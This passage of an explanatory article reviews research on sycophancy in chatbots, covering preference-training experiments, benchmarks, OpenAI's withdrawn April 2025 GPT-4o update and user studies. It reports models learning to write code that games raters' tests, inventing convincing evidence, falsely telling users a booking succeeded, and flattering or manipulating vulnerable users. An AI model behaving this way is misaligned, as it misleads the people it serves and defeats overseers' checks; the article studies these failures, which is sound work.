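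The researchers compared each model before and after preference training. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar stories.

| | Story questions, general reward model | Story questions, specialized reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
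| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but raters approved of them more often and made more mistakes in judging them. Raters spent slightly longer checking programs the models wrote after training, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not making less effort.

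Before training, when the story model was wrong, it often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests raters tended to write. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

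The design of the programming experiment made this result likely. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their raters relied on similar tests, and it correlated with the raters' verdicts. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong programs misled raters far less.

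Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found a more serious problem with the story questions (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The reward models never saw the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The model being trained saw such a short extract that it could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

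Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they left out part of the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot be its only cause. They did not repeat the human ratings, the training with the specialized reward model or the programming task.

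According to the check, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack the full facts too. That fairly describes many credence goods. But a developer who wanted correct answers would normally show both models the text, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to ordinary preference training. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when the reward cannot depend on the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that models can learn to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on ratings from live users.

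### How sycophantic current models are

Sycophancy is easy to measure on questions with a right answer, but people also ask chatbots for advice about their jobs and relationships. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such questions. They define "social sycophancy" as protecting a user's desired self-image too much, whether by praising the user or by not challenging them. They compared people's answers to 3,027 requests for advice with those of 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

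| Answers that | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the user's feelings or views | 72% | 22% |
| Avoid giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accept the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

Much of this difference is in manner, and the people who answered may have been blunter than most users would like. Accepting a mistaken framing is more likely to affect the substance of the advice. On a separate set of statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models failed to challenge the assumption 86 per cent of the time.

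The benchmark's moral judgement test checks whether the models tell different audiences different things. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had sided with the writer of each post. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, then asked the models to judge both versions. In 48 per cent of conflicts, the models told each party that they were not in the wrong.

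In a conflict that really had a guilty party, a consistent judge would blame one side rather than clear both. However, a wrongdoer's account can leave out or soften damaging facts, and GPT-4o may have done the same when it rewrote the stories. Some of the contradictory verdicts may therefore have been reasonable judgements of different stories. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

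*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that Cheng and colleagues also found that human preference datasets reward social sycophancy, although the differences between preferred and rejected answers were small. To reduce it, they rewrote users' questions in the third person, so that the model would seem to be judging someone else. They also used direct preference optimization to train models on pairs of better and worse answers, and tested models that others had tuned for truthfulness. The results were mixed. Removing sycophancy is not always desirable, since a grieving user may want comfort more than a challenge.

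Measured rates of sycophancy vary widely. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which users simply stated an opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with wrong opinions 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and rates ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

The Meta researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing. The rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Some Claude models were close to zero, even though Anthropic adopted preference training early, so a model trained on preferences does not have to be very sycophantic. The lower figures do not prove that models have improved since 2025, because the two tests used different questions and standards.

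Models in the Meta test gave in an average of 34.2 per cent of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it. The messages in the two groups were not identical, but the size of the difference suggests that models gave in most often to the people who most needed correcting.

Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. Benchmarks often send questions through a developer's programming interface, while most people use a website or an app, where the developer may add instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapted the ELEPHANT tests to compare the two and found different rates of social sycophancy. A low benchmark score may therefore not apply to the chatbot that the public uses.

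### Whether the models know better

Models that agree with a user's mistake often give the right answer when the user expresses no view. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 15 famous poems. They checked that each chatbot could name the poet, then asked it to analyse the poem in a prompt that named the wrong poet. The chatbots often repeated the mistake without correcting it. One identified John Donne as the author of "Song", but named Sylvia Plath when the user did.

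By the standard applied to the stock analysts, this is knowing distortion. The poem's author had not changed, and a user who had the wrong poet needed to hear the right one. Evidence from inside the models also suggests this. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes research that traced sycophancy to the later ones, where the user's opinion overrode facts the model had learned. If that is correct, the model had the right answer available when it gave the wrong one, though this does not mean that it intended to deceive anyone.

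When a model changes its answer after a user asks "Are you sure?", the change is harder to interpret, partly because an uncertain model may answer differently on a second attempt anyway. The chatbots also changed correct answers after stating high confidence in them, but a model's stated confidence can be wrong.

The formula from Shapira and colleagues suggests that training adds the most sycophancy where the model was already divided between agreeing with the user and correcting them. Some of the added sycophancy may therefore be like an unsure adviser giving way to a client, and some like an adviser agreeing with a client they know is wrong.

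The story model that Wen and colleagues trained usually received too little of the story to determine the right answer. Like the Gujarat auditors who reported pollution they had not measured, it supplied convincing evidence for a conclusion it could not check.

The researchers also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The model's internal activity may not have reflected the errors, or the method may have looked for the wrong signs.

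### Other sources of agreement

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference training did not create all of this behaviour. The model could have learned to agree with people in either of two earlier stages. Developers first train a language model to predict existing text, in which people often go along with what others have just said, and then to imitate examples of good answers. But the researchers point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning, and Claude 2's did not.

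Following instructions can also look like sycophancy. A user might ask for an analysis of a poem that they wrongly attribute to Sylvia Plath. A model that has learned to do what users ask may analyze the poem without questioning the attribution, whether or not raters ever rewarded agreement. The user is still misled, but the remedy would be to teach the model when to question a request.

Many developers now use AI models in place of some human raters, and these models can introduce their own bias toward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta researchers asked a model to write marking criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and those for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged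 the user's position.

The researchers trained copies of a small language model with these criteria and other copies with criteria for the opposite qualities. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time and the second 36.9 per cent. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. It also grew as training went on, as the theory of amplification would predict:

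| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

The researchers picked these 20 qualities from more than 3,600 because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When 20 qualities were chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant instruction to an AI judge can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

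A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Many chatbots store information about their users and add it to later conversations. When the Meta researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the added text alone did not explain the increase.

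The profile gives the model better clues about what the user wants to hear, much as a remark about a friend's opinion did for the Indian insurance agents. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The researchers suggest that developers could withhold the profile when a user needs a factual correction, but the chatbot would first have to detect that the user was wrong.

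## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

Developers can train a chatbot on free ratings from its users as well as on the judgements of paid annotators. ChatGPT, for example, lets users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much.

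OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides praising users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

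### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI trains its chatbots on a combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on "short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that the update's changes had together weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

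OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If one new signal makes up 20 per cent of the reward, the frank answer still leads by 0.14 points:

0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

If both new signals make up 20 per cent each, the flattering answer moves slightly ahead:

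0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02

Testing each new signal separately would not reveal a problem. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently before combining them, and it reports that each change in this update "had looked beneficial individually".

The update also altered ChatGPT's memory of its users and added more recent data, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings mattered. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. ChatGPT's system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports a claim by the hacker Pliny the Liberator that the prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe" before OpenAI revised it.

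Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company. Staff examined the components of the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could test this directly by retraining the model without the ratings and comparing the two versions, but it doesn't mention doing so in either of its accounts. It also gives no figure in either account for how much more sycophantic the model had become. The incident is good evidence that the combined changes made ChatGPT more flattering. The claim that the ratings were an important cause is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own diagnosis.

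### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI put the update through several kinds of check before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
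| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Favourable |
| Expert testing | Staff members' impressions after talking to the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the formal evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

An A/B test gives some users the new version, leaves others with the old one and compares the results. Training rewarded the model for earning good thumbs ratings, and the test measured the same ratings, so a model that won approval by flattery would do well in both. The back-checks on Gujarat's auditors worked because someone else repeated the measurements, but the A/B test had no such independent check. The test also tracked usage, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the new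 version were more likely to come back every day.

The expert testers judged the answers themselves, but accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few people's impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

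The testers had not stopped the update, but public criticism then led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. The complaints came from the most vocal users, so they don't show that most users disliked the update. People may also enjoy compliments at first but tire of them over many conversations, which a short test would miss.

The criticism also had a limited effect, because it led OpenAI to remove the crudest flattery but a milder form remained. OpenAI restored a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

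OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. Its first statement promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This resembles the proposal to survey students after they have taken later courses, although later ratings still won't reflect mistakes that users never discover.

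### A controlled version with simulated users

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested this kind of training under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers from their point of view. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model towards those with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones. The method needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, which a thumbs button provides.

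The simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or answers to political questions. The model's answers were mostly acceptable at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking task, the software returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Because the model had received the error message, a false report of success was a knowing distortion.

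At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then divided the users who wanted encouragement for harmful habits into "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others, who did not. Background notes hinted at which users were gameable, for instance by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour and to treat everyone else properly. This happened even when the researchers did not tell the model that these users were gullible.

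A hypothetical example helps to explain why so few gameable users were enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 0.5 points and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 0.48 points on average, while one that encouraged only the gameable 2 per cent would gain 0.01. A small group can therefore shape the model's behaviour as long as the model can distinguish its members from other users. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about them.

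Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75 per cent of the data. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the model did better on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

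When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on the benchmarks as it had before training, including on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. A developer that adds a general sycophancy test to its release checks, as OpenAI promised to do, could therefore still miss a model that misleads only a few people.

When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A seller might similarly come to believe in the product with the highest commission. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

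The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They argue that the simulated ratings are realistic for at least a minority of users, and the 2 per cent result means that a minority would be enough to produce manipulation. They also found similar harm with larger models from another family, Google's Gemma-2. The experiment shows that training on users' approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does so.

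Later evidence makes two of its assumptions more plausible. One is that models can use what they know about a person, as they did in the Meta researchers' test with user profiles. The other is that some users are especially vulnerable. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. None of this shows that ChatGPT had learned to single out vulnerable users.

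### When users wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to be less sycophantic by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the main chat version scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. If OpenAI used the same scoring for training and testing, these figures may make the model look better than it is, much as the April ratings did.

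OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT at the same time, and some users who loved GPT-4o for its warmth protested immediately. They found GPT-5 stiff and robotic by comparison, according to Surge AI, which paid evaluators to compare the two. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers in response, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Less than four months earlier, user complaints had led the company to withdraw another version of GPT-4o for flattering people.

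It is not clear that these users wanted to hear false things. OpenAI (2026) says they liked GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move work such as creative writing to a new model. A chatbot can be both warm and accurate. Users had also lost a familiar product overnight, in a release that Altman admitted was bumpier than he had hoped (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

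Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found chatbots' praise irritating, and some feared that it would confirm harmful thoughts. People dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often wanted an affirming chatbot. Some users checked for sycophancy by pretending to be someone else and comparing the answers, much as researchers do. One user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so the posts cannot show how common these views were among users in general.

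The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, also published in October, included new safety tests for the default model, including one for emotional reliance.

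OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could use it in customized chatbots until 3 April. By then, OpenAI reported, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day. The company had restored it only for subscribers, so that figure is weak evidence of how many would have chosen it if everyone could. A small group begged Altman to keep it. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it", Fortune (2026) reports.

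### Live feedback in 2026

OpenAI still uses its customers' reactions to shape ChatGPT. It says that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, as reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. These statements could mean that designers read complaints and adjusted the model, or that training rewarded answers with good ratings. The second would carry more risk of repeating April's problem, because training can produce ways of pleasing people that no designer would have chosen.

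Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals", and interprets this as relying more on user feedback to increase engagement. The GPT-5 system used such signals somewhat more safely. OpenAI trained its router, the component that decided which model should answer each message, on both users' preferences and measured correctness. Where correctness can be measured, it can count against an answer that is merely popular.

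Other companies have also released chatbots and retrained them on users' reactions; Williams and colleagues cite examples from 2023 and 2024. These examples predate the ChatGPT incident, so they do not show whether the companies have since changed their methods.

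## Whether users prefer and keep using sycophantic chatbots

Competition led car inspectors to pass more cars, because drivers wanted their cars to pass. Chatbot companies will face similar pressure if people prefer chatbots that flatter them. The public reaction to ChatGPT doesn't settle whether people do, since users complained about the flattering update of April 2025 but also protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

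Two large experiments from 2026 tested this more directly, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people preferred a sycophantic chatbot even though it made them less willing to make up after a quarrel. In the other, people slightly disliked extra sycophancy, and talking to an ordinary, fairly sycophantic chatbot made the choices of people with opposite inclinations more similar.

### Advice about personal conflicts

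Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice from ELEPHANT, a benchmark some of these researchers had built; 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong; and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

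On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because people endorsed 39 per cent of the actions in the requests for advice and the paper gives each model's result as a difference from that figure. The models also sided with 51 per cent of the Reddit writers, all of whom readers had judged to be wrong, and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions. These rates cover only replies that clearly endorsed or criticized the action. The typical model gave such a reply to only about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

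The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

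| Effect of the sycophantic reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict, varied style | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. About 75 per cent of those who had read critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read sycophantic advice. The sycophantic advice was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

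Despite these effects, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher and trusted the chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more. They also rated their likelihood of consulting it again about 13 per cent higher on average. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that an AI had written the advice changed how much it affected their judgement, although participants trusted advice more when they thought it came from a person.

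Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest", so they may have approved of bad advice because they thought it was good. These ratings therefore don't show that people knowingly chose flattery over truth.

### Advice about economic decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether chatbots push people further towards what they already wanted to do. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decision tasks each from a set of 30. Some tasks had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on the participant's preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The researchers took the tasks from other economists' earlier work, so they could not pick ones that favoured a particular result.

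For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, talked to a standard chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Every participant experienced all three conditions. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It offered 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82 per cent predicted that such a chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

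It did the reverse. Without a chatbot, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After talking to the standard chatbot, people who had leaned towards a higher number chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than they would have alone, and people who had leaned towards a lower number chose 0.103 higher:

change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22

The conversation therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many of the individual changes could be due to chance.

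Convergence alone doesn't show that the advice was good, because choices would also converge if a chatbot gave everyone the same wrong figure. The tasks with correct answers provide better evidence, since participants' errors on them were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the standard chatbot. For the other tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann could show only that participants felt more confident in their choices.

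The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the benefit. About 77 per cent of its arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62 per cent for the standard one. The gap between the two groups was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller with the more sycophantic chatbot than with no chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy made the advice less informative, but it did not drive people further apart than no advice would have.

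Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and allow for it. Someone who knows that 60 per cent of a chatbot's arguments usually support the user's side can take an even split as a warning. This would explain why the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of other participants. Choices also converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts or more opposing arguments, but convergence was unrelated to the length of the conversation. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomize what the chatbot mentioned or how often people used AI.

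### Whether companies would gain from more flattery

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was. They also chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later task. The researchers carried out one of these choices for 1 per cent of participants, so each choice had a small chance of taking effect.

| | Effect of the extra sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | −0.07 |
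| Enjoyment, out of 5 | −0.03 |
| Choosing the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points |

The effect on choice was significant only at the 10 per cent level. It was also small compared with the effect of a better model, since participants chose GPT-5.2 again about 5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. The results are weak evidence that people dislike extra flattery, but fairly good evidence that adding it to this kind of advice would not win a company many users.

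To see whether companies were adding sycophancy anyway, the researchers sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, from 17 companies. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's standard chatbot. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, with no significant trend after 2024. The test covers only each model's first reply about an economic decision, so it would not detect an increase in flattery about people's relationships or writing.

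### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies is the comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that criticized the user, so their result combines the effects of flattery and criticism.

In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher out of 7 for being in the right than people who talked to a critical one. They cannot say how much of this difference came from flattery raising the ratings and how much came from criticism lowering them. For example, if people who had talked to nobody rated themselves 4.5, flattery might raise that to 5.5 while criticism had no effect, or flattery might raise it to only 4.7 while criticism lowered it to 3.7. The study left out a neutral chatbot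 because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, with a second model removing any approving language from its replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people used either this chatbot or a sycophantic one to think through a conflict. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing that person's side. This suggests that criticism produced part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. However, people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else, so the two results are compatible even if flattery matters.

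The ratings fit the same explanation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the baseline had no special instructions. A separate test measured how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

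| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction compared with the objective version, on a five-point scale | Respect compared with the objective version, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | — | — |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

Participants liked the objective version least, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. With only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small increase in their ratings. The instructions also changed the chatbot's manner, and people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself.

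Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred roughly the ordinary amount of sycophancy to much less. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred the ordinary amount to a greater amount. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to keep the sycophancy their models already have, but little reason to add to it.

The subject of the advice may also matter, because an apology can threaten a person's self-image in a way that a tax calculation does not. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but their moral tasks involved things like sharing money with strangers, not the participant's own behaviour towards a friend. They accept that sycophancy could do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity.

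*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of this work.

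Real incentives explain less of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues relied on what participants said they would do, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann also had their participants make a choice with real consequences. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also gave the more sycophantic chatbot lower ratings, even though nothing depended on those ratings.

An experiment on real conflicts could test these explanations by assigning people to an ordinary, flattering or critical chatbot, or to no chatbot. The researchers could then record who apologized and which chatbots people went back to without being paid.

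### After three weeks of use

Flattery might also affect how people feel about talking to each other. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, they said they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from friends and family than from AI. In a second experiment, a sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than a neutral one, though its practical advice was no more helpful.

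In a third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, then discussed their problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take slightly more effort to make this person understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

The researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which approval could be harmful. The table compares the sycophantic and neutral groups.

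| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions, out of 7 | 5.51, compared with 5.70 |
| How much more people felt understood by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 |
| Preference for asking friends and family over the chatbot | Smaller by 0.37 points |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |

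The fall in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had planned that comparison as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. Participants did not withdraw from other people during the three weeks, but they felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

Finally, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. This doesn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's results, because the neutral chatbot was less approving than an ordinary one.

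None of this shows how long people would choose to keep using a sycophantic chatbot. The researchers paid participants for the three weeks of conversations, and people chose between the three chatbots after only a few turns with each. OpenAI employees said that people who tried the withdrawn update were more likely to return each day, but that update also changed things other than sycophancy.

Records of real conversations are harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who had become caught up in delusions, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over a few months. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot told users that they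 or their ideas had grand significance. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to send or prompt them.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

A company might have a reason to make its chatbot sycophantic even if users never rewarded agreement. Cheng and Reshidi show this with a mathematical model in which users check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

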